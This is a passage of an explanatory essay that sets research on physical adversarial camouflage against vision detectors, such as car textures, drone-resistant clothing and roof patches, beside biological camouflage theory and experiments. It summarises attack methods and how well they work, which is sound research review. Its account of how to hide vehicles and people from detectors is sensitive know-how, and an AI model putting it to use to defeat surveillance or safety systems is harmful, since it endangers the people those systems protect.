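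With *n* views whose gradients are all perpendicular, each view gains 1/√*n*, so the attacker needs √*n* times the budget. Twenty-five such views would need five times as much. Views of the same object usually have something in common, however. If every pair of gradients has the same cosine ρ, and ρ is not negative, the budget needed is

1 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The expression under the root is the same as the one for the noise in an average of repeated looks, with ρ in place of the correlation *r*. The match is exact because a correlation is the cosine of an angle. A direction common to all the gradients limits how much extra views can raise the budget the attacker needs, just as noise common to all the looks limits how much an observer can gain from looking again. When ρ is 0.5, 25 views need 1.39 times the budget of one view, and an unlimited number would need only 1.41 times. When ρ is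 0.1, the figures are 2.71 and 3.16.

These numbers illustrate the reasoning but are not estimates of how difficult a real attack would be. Luo and colleagues found that networks respond linearly only to small changes near a recognised object, but printed patterns are usually bold. Limiting the change to each pixel, or the area of a patch, would give different figures from limiting total length. The gradients also differ in size between views, so a plain average gives more weight to the views where they are largest.

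### A texture for a car

Later researchers kept the objective of expectation over transformation and worked to make the simulated conditions more realistic. For vehicles, many also moved from patches to textures that cover much of the body, because a patch on one side can't be seen when the camera moves to the other.

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) build a three-dimensional model of the car from photographs by Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft-edged coloured blobs. Ordinarily, each blob can change colour with the viewing direction. That reproduces highlights well, but it also lets the optimisation find a slightly different pattern for each view, which nobody can print. Lou and colleagues therefore separate surface colour from lighting and let the attack change only the surface. They can then also relight the car during optimisation, while an image-translation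 model repaints the background to match.

Lou and colleagues also changed how often the optimisation samples each view. When they mapped the failures of three earlier methods, all three failed at similar combinations of height and direction, although their camouflage patterns differed. They attribute this to the shape of the car and to the parts that carry no camouflage. Ordinary sampling treats all combinations alike, so gradients from the easy views can outweigh those from the hard ones. The new method keeps a running score of how difficult each combination is and samples the difficult ones more often, which shifts the objective from the average towards the worst case.

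The simulated test used 4,320 images, taken from all the way round the car in six kinds of weather and light, at four distances from 5 to 20 metres and ten camera heights from level with the car to directly overhead. For YOLOv3, the detector used to make the pattern, average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.02. Averaged over YOLOv3 and five other detectors, it fell from 0.63 to 0.07. Two larger and more recent models were much less affected: DINO fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP from 0.94 to 0.67.

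Relighting contributed most to the improvement. Without it, the average precision over the six detectors was 0.13 instead of 0.07. Without the matching backgrounds it was 0.11, and without the extra training on difficult views it was 0.10.

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale toy Audi and photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. They took about 1,200 pictures for each pattern, using two camera heights and three light levels. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.91 for the unaltered toy to 0.28 with the new pattern. The pattern worked best in normal light, where average precision was 0.18, compared with 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light.

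The attack thus removed 96 per cent of the detector's average precision in simulation and 69 per cent on the toy. The physical test covered a smaller range of heights and distances, so it should have been easier for the attack. However, the two tests used different cars and pictures, so comparing them does not show exactly how much effectiveness the attack lost between simulation and a physical sticker. They also do not show how well the pattern would work on a full-size car outdoors.

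Lou and colleagues ran the same two tests on five earlier patterns (RAUCA-E2E, GCAC, GRAC, ACTIVE and DTA). The table shows YOLOv3's average precision, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Pattern | Simulation | Toy car, all light levels | Toy car, low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| GCAC | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
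| GRAC | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| DTA | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

ACTIVE was weaker than RAUCA-E2E, GCAC and GRAC in simulation but stronger than all three on the toy. In low light, GCAC and GRAC lost most of their effect, while ACTIVE kept most of it. The pattern that ranks best in simulation may therefore not work best when printed, even against the same detector.

### Clothing for views from a drone

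Clothes are harder to camouflage than a car because they fold and the body inside them moves. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed a printed shirt and trousers to hide a person from detectors that process drone images. An image generator produces the texture, and rendering software wraps it around three-dimensional human figures in many poses. During optimisation, the viewing direction and the figure's size vary, and the software estimates the lighting in the background and lights the figure to match.

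Many earlier attacks on person detectors lowered the confidence score for the label "person". Yan and colleagues instead penalise the largest overlap between the real person and any box that the detector confidently labels "person". The attack can succeed by removing the box, moving it away or changing its label. The objective also favours colours close to military palettes so that people are less likely to notice the wearer.

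In simulation, the pattern hid the person from Faster R-CNN, the detector used to make it, 93.0 per cent of the time. The rate stayed between 93.0 and 93.4 per cent whether the box had to overlap the person by 1 per cent or 50 per cent to count as a detection. The detector therefore seems to have missed the person entirely, because the rate would have risen under the stricter overlap rule if the pattern had mostly shifted the boxes.

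Varying the figure's size during training mattered a great deal. When Yan and colleagues left this step out, success fell to 59.0 per cent. This agrees with the earlier finding by Lu's group that a stop-sign pattern made without regard to distance worked best at one distance.

For the outdoor test, a drone filmed one person wearing the printed clothes from different distances and directions. Yan and colleagues chart the success rates for five detectors at several confidence thresholds and describe them as strong. They do not state the rates in the text, so they give no exact number for the drop from the 93 per cent reached in simulation. Their success rate is the share of all frames in which the detector missed the person, including any in which it would have missed someone in ordinary clothes.

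The training views covered every horizontal direction but only low camera angles, from 2 to 18 degrees of elevation. A drone camera at a height of 20 metres views a person at 18 degrees from about 60 metres away, and the angle gets steeper as the drone approaches. From directly overhead, the camera would capture mostly head and shoulders, a view the training did not include.

### From the simulator to the real object

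Few groups have printed a pattern for a full-size vehicle. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a real Audi with one for *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*. Their attack targets models that merge images from six cameras into a single overhead map of the surroundings. It compares this map with one made from the same scene without the car, and adjusts the texture to make the two maps as similar as possible where the car is.

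In simulation, the attacked model's average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.19. The real-car result was how often a model detected the car in its normal paint but missed it in camouflage from the same view. This happened in 49.6 per cent of cases for the model used to make the pattern, and in 51.2 per cent on average for three others. The simulated and real results use different measures, so subtracting one from the other would not give the loss from simulation to the real car.

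The real-world figure of 49.6 per cent is harder to interpret when compared with the results for an earlier pattern, CNCA. In simulation, CNCA barely affected the same model, lowering its average precision from 0.62 to 0.57, but on the real car it succeeded 30 per cent of the time. Some of that success may come from differences between the photo sessions, or from the effect of any bold pattern on a car. Testing a third covering with a random design would show how much of the 49.6 per cent depends on the optimisation.

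Lyu and colleagues name lighting and the distortion of a flat print on a curved body as likely causes of the gap between simulation and reality, but they have not yet measured how much each contributes. Detectors also behave differently in a simulator. The models, trained on real photographs, did so badly on simulated images that Lyu and colleagues gave them some extra training on these before testing the attack.

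*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 65.7 to 72.8 per cent on three groups of models, in tests with a 1:18 model car at various angles and distances. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to simulated scenes that did not match the physical test site.

More variety in the simulation does not always help. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) made patches against a detector of cars in aerial images. They trained one version with changes in size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and another with those changes plus weather effects such as snow, rain and fog. Adding weather to the training reduced the average drop in the detector's scores caused by a patch on the car's roof from 72.6 to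 53.8 per cent on ordinary images, and from 64.1 to 54.4 per cent even on images with weather effects. A random patch lowered the scores on ordinary images by 29.1 per cent.

Woo and Lee conclude that training with weather effects is unnecessary here. The linear model would predict the drop if weather effects call for different changes to the patch than the other transformations do. But Woo and Lee also report average precision, which on ordinary images was 6.0 per cent for the roof patch trained without weather effects and 4.1 per cent for the one trained with them. By that measure, the second patch was slightly stronger. The two measures can disagree because average precision ignores the size of the scores. The experiment shows that training with weather effects changed the attack, but not whether it made the attack weaker.

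The best position for a patch also depended on whether the test was digital or physical. In digital images, strips on the ground around the car lowered the scores by 85.5 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for a patch on its roof. The roof patch did better in the physical results, which Woo and Lee credit to an earlier paper. With a parked car in sunshine, it reduced the average score to 25 and 29 per cent of its normal value in two sets of footage, while the strips reduced it to 43 and 75 per cent. Woo and Lee attribute the roof patch's advantage to its more consistent visibility.

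### Views that the attacker did not practise

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported a 96.4 per cent success rate for flat adversarial images under new transformations drawn from the same distribution they had used to make the images. This shows that the images' success does not depend on the particular transformations used to make them. It does not show whether the images would work at a sharper angle or in fog, and Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution.

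By standard probability theory, if no condition is more than *K* times as common in real use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most *K* times the failure rate in the test. For example, if *K* is 3, a pattern that fails 3.6 per cent of the time in testing could fail at most 10.8 per cent of the time in use. No *K* is large enough to cover a condition that the test left out, so the test result can't be used to estimate the failure rate under that condition.

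Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes provide the most direct tests of such conditions. Patches made without expectation over transformation worked in almost no view other than the one they were made for. Optimizing patches over mild transformations helped a little, and using strong ones considerably widened the range of views in which the patches worked. Even stronger transformations brought no consistent further gain.

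In Yuan and Zhang's experiments, the kind of transformation used to optimise a patch mattered more than the amount. Geometric changes, such as rotation, size and perspective, gave nearly all the benefit across viewing angles. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and image compression, or only for the effects of a low-quality camera, had success rates close to zero in most views. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

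The same study's physical tests show that the transformations used to develop an attack can be unrealistic. Many attackers simulate different views by warping a flat patch, a shortcut that Yuan and Zhang compared with their three-dimensional reconstruction. The table gives the real success rates and the predictions from both methods by distance and angle.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Real success | Flat patch | 3D reconstruction |
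|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All views | All angles | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The flat method made its worst error in close views from a steep angle. The angle alone cannot explain the error, because the real patches succeeded two thirds of the time at equally steep angles from 1 to 3 metres away. An attacker who practises with flat patches would not know that the close, steep views were failing.

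The reconstruction matched the photographs much better in close views, but beyond 3 metres its results were too optimistic by 15 to 17 points. The reported 99.3 per cent agreement compares only the two overall averages, 46.0 and 45.3 per cent, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely on the reconstruction mainly at short and medium distances, where the match was best.

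Tests with people show similar limits. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes patches built from clusters of pixels instead of single pixels, so that the pattern keeps more of its structure when its size in the picture changes. People held up the patches while turning, moving around and stretching. The patches sometimes suppressed detection, but even the best ones remained sensitive to lighting and to the person's pose, position and orientation.

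The object's shape is another condition that usually stays fixed during optimisation. Lyu and colleagues say that a texture is tied to the shape of one vehicle and must be optimised again for another class of vehicle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, however, reports that a texture made for an SUV kept a strong effect on a sports car and a minibus. The two attacks used different models and objectives, so both reports may be right. Testing the same texture on several vehicles against the same detectors would show how much its effect depends on shape.

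## One fixed pattern for several backgrounds

A moth that rests on both pale and dark bark can match one closely or both partly. Biologists call the close match specialist camouflage and the partial match compromise or generalist camouflage. The US Army tried compromise camouflage with its universal uniform, which was meant for desert, woodland and city. An attacker who wants one adversarial input to work in many views has a similar choice, because a change that makes the input more effective in one view can make it less effective in another.

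### The shape of the trade-off

A graph can show each possible pattern as a point, with its chance of survival on background A on the horizontal axis and on background B on the vertical axis. The best available patterns form a frontier. The pattern specialized for A is at the lower right end, the pattern specialized for B is at the upper left, and the compromises lie between them.

If the animal spends half its time on each background, patterns with the same average survival lie on a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees. The best pattern is the point where the frontier touches the highest such line. If the frontier bows away from the origin, that point lies near the middle, so a compromise is best. If it bows towards the origin, every compromise falls below the straight line between the two specialists, so a specialist is best. When A is more common than B, the lines are steeper and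 the best point moves towards the specialist on A.

Published names for these shapes are easy to misread. *Imperfect camouflage*, a review by Hughes, Liggins and Stevens (2019), calls the outward-bowed curve convex. *Animal camouflage*, by Houston, Stevens and Cuthill (2007), describes the same curve as concave down. Its graphs also show capture rates instead of survival, which turns the curve upside down.

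The original model comes from *Optimization of cryptic coloration in heterogeneous habitats* (Merilaita, Tuomi and Jormalainen, 1999). In the model, prey live in two microhabitats, and their chance of escaping detection depends on how well they match each one, how often they are there and how likely they are to meet a predator there. The shape of the trade-off between matching one microhabitat and matching the other determines whether the best coloration is a compromise or a specialist match to one. Greater danger in one microhabitat favours a better match to it, and prey that can choose freely should stay where they are safest.

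The frontier bows outwards when the two backgrounds look alike. A simple calculation, which is not a published result, shows how alike they must be. Suppose the backgrounds differ only in lightness, by an amount *D*, and survival falls with mismatch *m* along a bell curve, exp(−*m*²/2*w*²). The width *w* measures how much mismatch predators overlook. When *m* = *w*, survival is 61 per cent of its maximum, which the table sets to 1.

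| Difference between backgrounds | Specialist on its own background | Specialist on the other | Specialist's average | Halfway pattern on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2*w* | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 3*w* | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

When the two backgrounds differ by 2*w* or less, the halfway pattern has the highest average survival. Beyond that, average survival has two peaks, one near each specialist.

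The width depends on the predator's eyes. A predator with blurred vision or fewer types of colour receptor misses larger differences, so the same two backgrounds look more alike to it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest that compromise may be more common in species hunted by mammals than in those hunted by birds.

### Predators that choose where to hunt

The 1999 model kept the predators' behaviour fixed, while Houston and colleagues let predators respond to the prey's camouflage. In their model, a predator travels for a time τ between patches, stays for a time *T*₁ or *T*₂ depending on the type of patch, and catches each prey animal there at a rate *C*₁ or *C*₂. The prey's pattern sets both rates, and a better match to one type of patch means a worse match to the other. If both types are equally common and hold one prey animal on average, the predator's rate of intake is

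γ = [(1 − e^(−*C*₁*T*₁)) + (1 − e^(−*C*₂*T*₂))] / (2τ + *T*₁ + *T*₂)

Each term in the numerator is the share of prey that the predator finds before it leaves. The predator chooses its two staying times to maximize γ, and the best pattern for the prey minimizes this maximum.

Houston and colleagues found that a travel time of 20 strongly favoured specialists and a travel time of 0.2 favoured compromise. Solving their equations for a pure specialist and an even compromise, with a straight-line trade-off (*C*₁ + *C*₂ = 1), shows why.

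| Travel time | Intake from specialist prey | Intake from compromise prey | Share of compromise prey found per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 34% |

After a long journey, a predator searches each patch thoroughly and finds nearly all the compromise prey, but perfect specialists all survive in the patches they match. When journeys are short, a predator loses little by leaving a patch where the prey are well hidden and moving to one where they stand out. As travel time approaches zero, its intake approaches the larger of *C*₁ and *C*₂, so prey do best when the two are equal.

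The 2019 review gives a different reason for the same result, which is that short journeys bring predators into many kinds of patch and so make them unlikely to specialise. The equations support Houston's account, in which short journeys let predators concentrate on one kind. At the time of the review, nobody had tested the effect of travel time in an experiment.

In the model, when patches of type 1 held ten times as many prey as patches of type 2, the best pattern matched type 1 almost perfectly, and predators then hunted only in type 2. Prey in type 1 still needed the close match, even though no predators hunted there, because any weaker match would have drawn them back.

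### Average, logarithm and worst case

Drawing straight lines on the graph assumes that only the plain average of survival matters. Suppose backgrounds A and B are equally common. A specialist survives 90 per cent of the time on A and 30 per cent on B, while a compromise survives 55 per cent of the time on both.

| Score | Specialist | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average natural logarithm | −0.65 | −0.60 |
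| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The specialist has the higher plain average, but the compromise does better on the other two scores. On the logarithmic score, the specialist loses more from its 0.3 than it gains from its 0.9.

The right score depends on whether each animal faces one background or several. If 1,000 moths each land on a random tree, about 600 would survive with the specialist pattern and 550 with the compromise, so the plain average is the right score. If one moth has to survive a day on each background, its chances multiply, giving 0.27 with the specialist pattern and 0.30 with the compromise. Averaging the logarithms of the survival chances ranks patterns in the same order as this product.

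Survival rates also multiply when a whole population meets A in one generation and B in another, for instance because a dry year turns the ground pale. After ten generations on each background, the compromise lineage would be about three times as large as the specialist one if both started at the same size and bred at the same rate. Biologists call the average growth factor per generation over the long run geometric-mean fitness. Houston and colleagues cite a related 1999 model in which Sasaki and De Jong found that a compromise can be evolutionarily stable when the habitat changes unpredictably after an animal develops but before selection acts on it.

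The proportions of the backgrounds matter too. With these survival rates, the specialist has the higher plain average if A makes up more than 42 per cent of the habitat, but it has the higher average logarithm only if A makes up more than 55 per cent. Its worst case is lower no matter how rare B is.

A species can also evolve several specialist forms. As long as half the population matches A and half matches B, 60 per cent of each generation survives, whichever background it meets. *The origin of polymorphic crypsis in a heterogeneous environment* (Nilsson and Ripa, 2010) models how one prey species in two connected habitats can split like this. A split seems most likely when movement between the habitats, the amount of predation and the strength of the trade-off are all intermediate.

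Expectation over transformation also averages logarithms, in this case logarithms of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label. If one pattern got probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 in two views and another got 0.55 in both, the method would score the second pattern higher, as geometric-mean fitness does. The formulas are the same, but in biology the logarithm follows from the way survivors multiply, while in the attack it is part of a loss function that researchers chose and can change. Lou and colleagues did so by sampling the difficult views of a car more often.

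Survival probabilities and classifier probabilities also mean different things. With a survival rate of 0.55, nearly half the animals die. A classifier that gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.55 makes the intended error every time, because no other label can score higher. At 0.3, the attack succeeds only if every other label scores lower. The compromise could therefore have an attack success rate of 100 per cent and the specialist 50 per cent, although the specialist has the higher average probability.

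A pattern should be scored by its worst case when the observer controls the viewing conditions. The predators in Houston's model nearly have this control when travel takes almost no time or energy, as does a drone that can circle a target until it finds the most revealing angle.

### Experiments with separate backgrounds

Experiments broadly support the prediction about similarity, though the result depends on which visual feature differs. The 2019 review describes a laboratory study in which birds hunted artificial prey on two backgrounds whose pattern elements differed in size. Prey with elements of an intermediate size survived well on both. In a later study with people, intermediate sizes did better than patterns specialized for one background when the two backgrounds were fairly similar, but only equally well when the backgrounds were less similar.

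The result was the opposite for lightness. In 2007, Sherratt and colleagues had people search for prey on light green and dark green backgrounds, and prey of an intermediate green survived poorly. In terms of the bell curve, the two greens were so far apart that observers noticed even half the difference.

Hughes, Briolat and colleagues (2023), in *Varying benefits of generalist and specialist camouflage*, compared these features using photographs. They paired images from eight types of background, including leaves, sand and brick, and blended each pair in different proportions. Triangular "moths" cut from a 75:25 blend were the specialists, and those cut from a 50:50 blend were the compromises. In an online game played 3,106 times, people had up to 15 seconds to find each moth and saw every moth on both of its backgrounds.

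Specialists did better overall. The odds that a moth escaped detection were 0.717 times as high for compromises as for specialists (95 per cent confidence interval 0.671 to 0.766). The gap grew as the two backgrounds became more different. Of the single features, the difference in lightness predicted the results best, followed by colour and then pattern. But these differences were measured from the images, and a given step in lightness may be easier to see than the corresponding step in pattern.

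The advantage also shifted during each search, from compromises, which survived about 7 per cent better for the first 1.5 seconds, to specialists, which survived about 20 per cent better after 2.5 seconds. This happened because people quickly found the specialists on the wrong background, so most of those left were on the right one. No individual moth became harder to find over time. Because the hazard ratio changed direction, a single Cox estimate would have been misleading, so the researchers used odds ratios for the overall comparison.

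A hurried search therefore favours compromises, but specialists gain the advantage when the search is thorough. Long travel times help specialists in the same way in Houston's model, because the predators then stay until they have found almost everything that is only partly hidden.

In a second experiment, with 1,204 plays, Hughes and colleagues showed each moth on leaves, bark, grass and shrubs. Specialists copied one background, while compromises blended two or all four. This time the overall odds of survival did not differ detectably between the three designs. Specialists did the same as or worse than compromises for most of the search, and better only after 10.5 seconds.

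As backgrounds are added, a specialist is well hidden on a smaller share of them. With the survival rates from the worked example, a specialist that survives 90 per cent of the time on one background and 30 per cent on every other would average 60 per cent over two backgrounds and 45 per cent over four. A compromise also becomes less well hidden, because a blend of four backgrounds resembles each of them less than a blend of two does. This may explain why the compromises caught up with the specialists but did not overtake them.

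### What to copy from a mixed background

These experiments all put the target on one background at a time. In a wood or a field, an animal may have several kinds of surface around it at once. Briolat, Arenas and colleagues (2021), in *Generalist camouflage can be more successful than microhabitat specialisation in natural environments*, tested camouflage in such settings with 780 flat model hares in 39 trials on farmland and in woodland. They painted some hares in the average colour of the whole scene and others to match grass, leaf litter, bramble or bracken. Volunteers walked through looking for the hares.

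The researchers recorded how close a walker came before finding each hare and used that distance in place of time in the survival analysis. Hares in the average colour had a hazard ratio of 0.543 compared with the specialists (95 per cent confidence interval 0.443 to 0.667). In an online version that measured search time, the ratio was 0.679 (0.663 to 0.695). The field trials had few participants, but the much larger online sample gave a consistent result.

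The average colour worked best because the patches of each plant type were much smaller than a hare. In photographs taken from 10 metres away, a hare covered about 33,000 pixels, while the median patch of each plant type covered between 20 and 52 pixels. A hare painted to match bracken therefore almost always had other plants around it too. Specialists survived better where more of their immediate surroundings were of the matching type. The contrast between a hare and its immediate surroundings also predicted detection better than whether the hare was a specialist or a generalist.

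The generalists' advantage depended on the specialist's colour. Online, the hazard for leaf-litter hares was 2.23 times that of the generalists, but for grass hares it was only 1.06 times. In the woodland, one grass colour beat one of the two generalist paints. These results show that an animal much larger than the patches around it benefits from matching their average. This is different from a compromise between two places that the animal visits in turn.

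Bond and Kamil found the same effect of scale in an earlier experiment in which blue jays hunted digital moths with evolving patterns. Specialist moths evolved on backgrounds made of large patches, and generalists on finely speckled ones.

Even within one type of background, some samples hide an animal better than others. The biologist John Endler influentially defined good camouflage as a random sample of the background. *Optimal background matching camouflage* (Michalis, Scott-Samuel and colleagues, 2017) shows with a short calculation why the most common sample should do better than a random one. If a share *p* of the background is pale and the rest is dark, a pale animal matches with probability *p*. An animal coloured at random in the same proportions matches with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.68.

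Michalis and colleagues took 505 samples of bark from photographs of 101 oak trees and measured how common each sample's colour and texture were. They printed 48 samples as triangular moths and pinned a set of them to trees in each of ten areas. Over 72 hours of bird predation, moths with both a common colour and a common texture survived best. A common texture raised the odds of survival by about 45 per cent if the colour was also common, but had no detectable effect if the colour was rare. The researchers suggest that birds notice the wrong colour from further away than the wrong texture, so texture only matters for moths whose colour hasn't already revealed them.

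In another test, 48 people searched a screen for 48 other bark samples, each against 48 photographs of bark. They took longer to find the common samples and missed them more often. Colour and texture each helped conceal the samples regardless of the other in this test, perhaps because everyone sat close enough to see both.

The best single pattern depends on how the penalty for a mismatch grows with its size. If the penalty grows with the square of the mismatch, the best pattern is the mean of the background samples, and if it grows in direct proportion, the best is the median. In nature the penalty levels off, because the worst outcome for an animal is being eaten. So when the background consists of large black and white patches, copying the more common colour is better than copying the mean, which is a grey that matches neither.

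### Compromise in wild animals

There is less evidence from nature, and in 2019 Hughes and colleagues found few studies designed to test for compromise in wild animals. A drab colour that roughly suits several habitats may be a true compromise, but it may also be a poor match that evolution has not yet improved, or cannot improve because of how the animal develops or its need to attract mates. Hughes and colleagues proposed comparing an animal's actual colouring with the best possible compromise for its known resting places, then testing both against predators.

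Not all species that can change colour match their background. Shore crabs become green-brown as they grow, whatever background researchers keep them on, and people find this colouring hard to detect in a range of habitats. Peppered moth caterpillars take on the colour of the twig they rest on, and when the twigs around them vary in colour, they seem to match one colour rather than take on an intermediate one.

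Grandón‐Ojeda, Székely and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Multiple Backgrounds*, photographed the eggs of the Kentish plover, a small shorebird, in 28 beach nests and 60 saltmarsh nests near Cádiz in Spain. They used models of bird and mammal vision to compare the eggs with the ground around them. The eggs' colour and pattern did not differ between habitats, although the backgrounds did. Egg colours resembled those found in both habitats, so the eggs can match both without being halfway between them. The parents' choice of nest site probably helps them match.

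The speckles on the eggs did not match the pattern of either habitat. They should make the eggs easier to detect at close range, but from further away, where a predator can't make out individual speckles, the eggs should be very well hidden. These conclusions come from the vision models, and the study did not compare how often predators took eggs of different colours.

### Selection compared with gradients

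Natural selection and expectation over transformation both improve a pattern through many small changes, but expectation over transformation uses much more information. The attacker has a gradient for every sampled view, while selection depends only on which animals survive and breed.

*CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022) describes a tool that simulates selection on a screen. It generates 24 targets from numerical "genes" for colour, spots, stripes and speckles, then shows them one at a time on photographs of natural scenes for a player to click as quickly as possible. The software ranks the targets by survival time, deletes the worst 16, and breeds the best eight. Each gene in the offspring is a randomly weighted average of the parents' values, sometimes with a mutation. In a demonstration on scrubland, leaf litter and spring vegetation, targets became harder to find over 15 generations,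 though more slowly on vegetation.

Choosing eight survivors out of 24 has 735,471 possible outcomes, so each choice carries less than 20 bits of information. A gradient for one triangular target, which covers about 5,600 pixels, would contain nearly 17,000 numbers for each view. It can combine thousands of changes that are each too small to matter alone. Selection would mostly miss such changes, because a target may survive longer than others just by appearing near the edge of the screen. CamoEvo could not produce a typical adversarial perturbation in any case, since its genes encode animal markings rather than separate pixels.

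The rule for choosing survivors can also favour specialists or compromises. Suppose 12 of the 24 targets are specialists and 12 are compromises, and each appears once, on one of two equally common backgrounds. Six specialists appear on the background they match and survive longest, while the other six are eliminated first. If the software kept only the best eight targets, it would keep six specialists and two compromises. If it deleted only the worst eight, the 16 survivors would be six specialists and ten compromises. Specialists get either excellent or terrible results in a single trial, which helps them when few targets are kept and hurts them when most are. Expectation over transformation depends less on this kind of luck because it averages over many views.

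CamoEvo's breeding method causes another problem when the backgrounds look very different. A black parent and a white parent have grey offspring, which would survive badly on black and white patches. Hancock and Troscianko suggest that in such habitats, mating between similar individuals might work better than random mating. Gradient methods also have trouble when average survival has two peaks, because small uphill steps from near one specialist lead to that specialist, even if the other is better. CamoEvo tries to avoid getting stuck by starting with widely varied genes and including some large mutations. An attacker using gradients can start again from a different pattern.

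Selection by wild birds was much harder to achieve. Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024), in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, printed CamoEvo patterns onto small oval shells and laid them in trays of gravel, four to a tray. Birds flipped the shells over to reach food underneath. The two shells that birds attacked last in each tray supplied the patterns for the next generation. The predators were carrion crows in one run of 11 generations and mainly a robin in another of 16. The birds encountered 1,296 prey in total.

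Improvements were small and inconsistent. In the crows' run on smooth gravel, the average colour difference between prey and background fell from 10.3 to 9.3, on a scale where birds should notice differences of 1 to 3. The difference in lightness fell further, from 7.1 to 3.5. On gravel with furrows, both differences rose slightly. Disruption of the prey's edges was the only measure that increased in every population.

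The researchers then repeated the experiment on a screen with 12 volunteers and added control populations in which the software chose survivors at random. When the prey started with the full range of colours that the birds had faced, their evolution did not differ detectably from that of the controls. When the prey started with colours close to those of the gravel, they came to match it better and became harder to find. Briolat and colleagues therefore advise caution about the specific trends in the field experiment.

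The researchers think that the volunteers learned to find the conspicuous prey faster than the prey improved. The bell curve suggests another possible reason. Far from the background's colour, survival is close to zero and the curve is almost flat, so prey with a slightly better pattern die nearly as fast as prey with a slightly worse one. Selection therefore has little to act on. But the logarithm of survival is steepest there, so an attacker who follows the gradient of the log-probability can improve a pattern that almost never works.

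That advantage depends on having a model of the observer whose output the attacker can trace back to the pattern. Nobody has such a model of a crow, but selection needs only the order in which the crow attacks the targets. An attacker who can query a model but see only its final label has to work from similarly sparse results. Collecting them can be slow. One run of the screen experiment took a volunteer about half an hour, and one run with wild birds took about a month.

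## Countershading and its dependence on light and posture

A moth lying flat on bark only has to match the bark. A caterpillar is rounded, so even if its skin matches a leaf exactly, sunlight makes its back brighter than its belly. How well countershading hides this difference depends on the light and the animal's posture, so it can change when a cloud passes or the animal turns.

### How a pattern cancels shading

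A matt surface scatters light equally in all directions. The light leaving it is proportional to the light arriving multiplied by the surface's reflectance, which is the share of light it reflects. Penacchio, Lovell and colleagues (2015), in *Three-Dimensional Camouflage*, used this rule to calculate the best countershading for a body of any shape. If *E*(*x*) is the light arriving at point *x* on the body and *L* is the brightness of the background, the body matches the background and shows no shading when its reflectance is

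*R*(*x*) = π*L* / *E*(*x*)

The constant π accounts for the spread of reflected light over many directions. Reflectance must be inversely proportional to illumination, so a point that receives four times as much light needs a quarter of the reflectance.

Suppose the sun delivers 4 units of light to an animal's back and 1 unit to its belly. If the back reflects 10% of that light and the belly 40%, both reflect 0.4 units and the shading vanishes. If cloud then reduces the light on the back to 2 units, the back reflects 0.2 units while the belly still reflects 0.4, so the animal looks darker on top. The table compares this pattern with a plain body and with a pattern suited to cloud.

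| Reflectance of back and belly | In sun (4 and 1) | Under cloud (2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: 0.2 and 0.2 | Back 4 times brighter | Back 2 times brighter |
| Sun pattern: 0.1 and 0.4 | No shading | Belly 2 times brighter |
| Cloud pattern: 0.2 and 0.4 | Back 2 times brighter | No shading |

Countershading cannot always cancel shading exactly, because no surface can reflect more light than it receives. An animal's back gets about as much light as level ground, so it needs the same reflectance as the ground, and the belly needs a higher one. On ground with a reflectance of 0.15, the belly would have to be pure white once the back received 6.7 times as much light as the belly. In a simulation of a deer in Scotland at midsummer, Penacchio and colleagues found that the whole body could match such ground under cloud, but that even a white belly was too dark at noon in sunshine.

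If every part of that deer's coat were darker, the deer could still look flat, but it would no longer match the ground. Hiding the body's shape and matching the background are therefore separate benefits. An animal that looks flat but has the wrong brightness may still escape a predator that searches for three-dimensional shapes.

An observer can walk around the animal without undoing the cancellation, provided the background stays the same, because a matt surface looks equally bright from every direction. An observer who looks up at the animal against the sky will usually see a silhouette, because no reflecting surface can be as bright as the sky.

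### Patterns for the wrong weather

Penacchio, Lovell and Harris (2018), in *Is countershading camouflage robust to lighting change due to weather?*, measured how much protection a pattern loses in light it isn't suited to. Nine students searched computer-generated scenes for a caterpillar-like target among 20 or 40 folded leaves. The leaves had the same colour and outline as the target, so only shading distinguished it. Half the scenes were sunny and half were cloudy. The target was either plain or had the ideal pattern for sunny or cloudy light.

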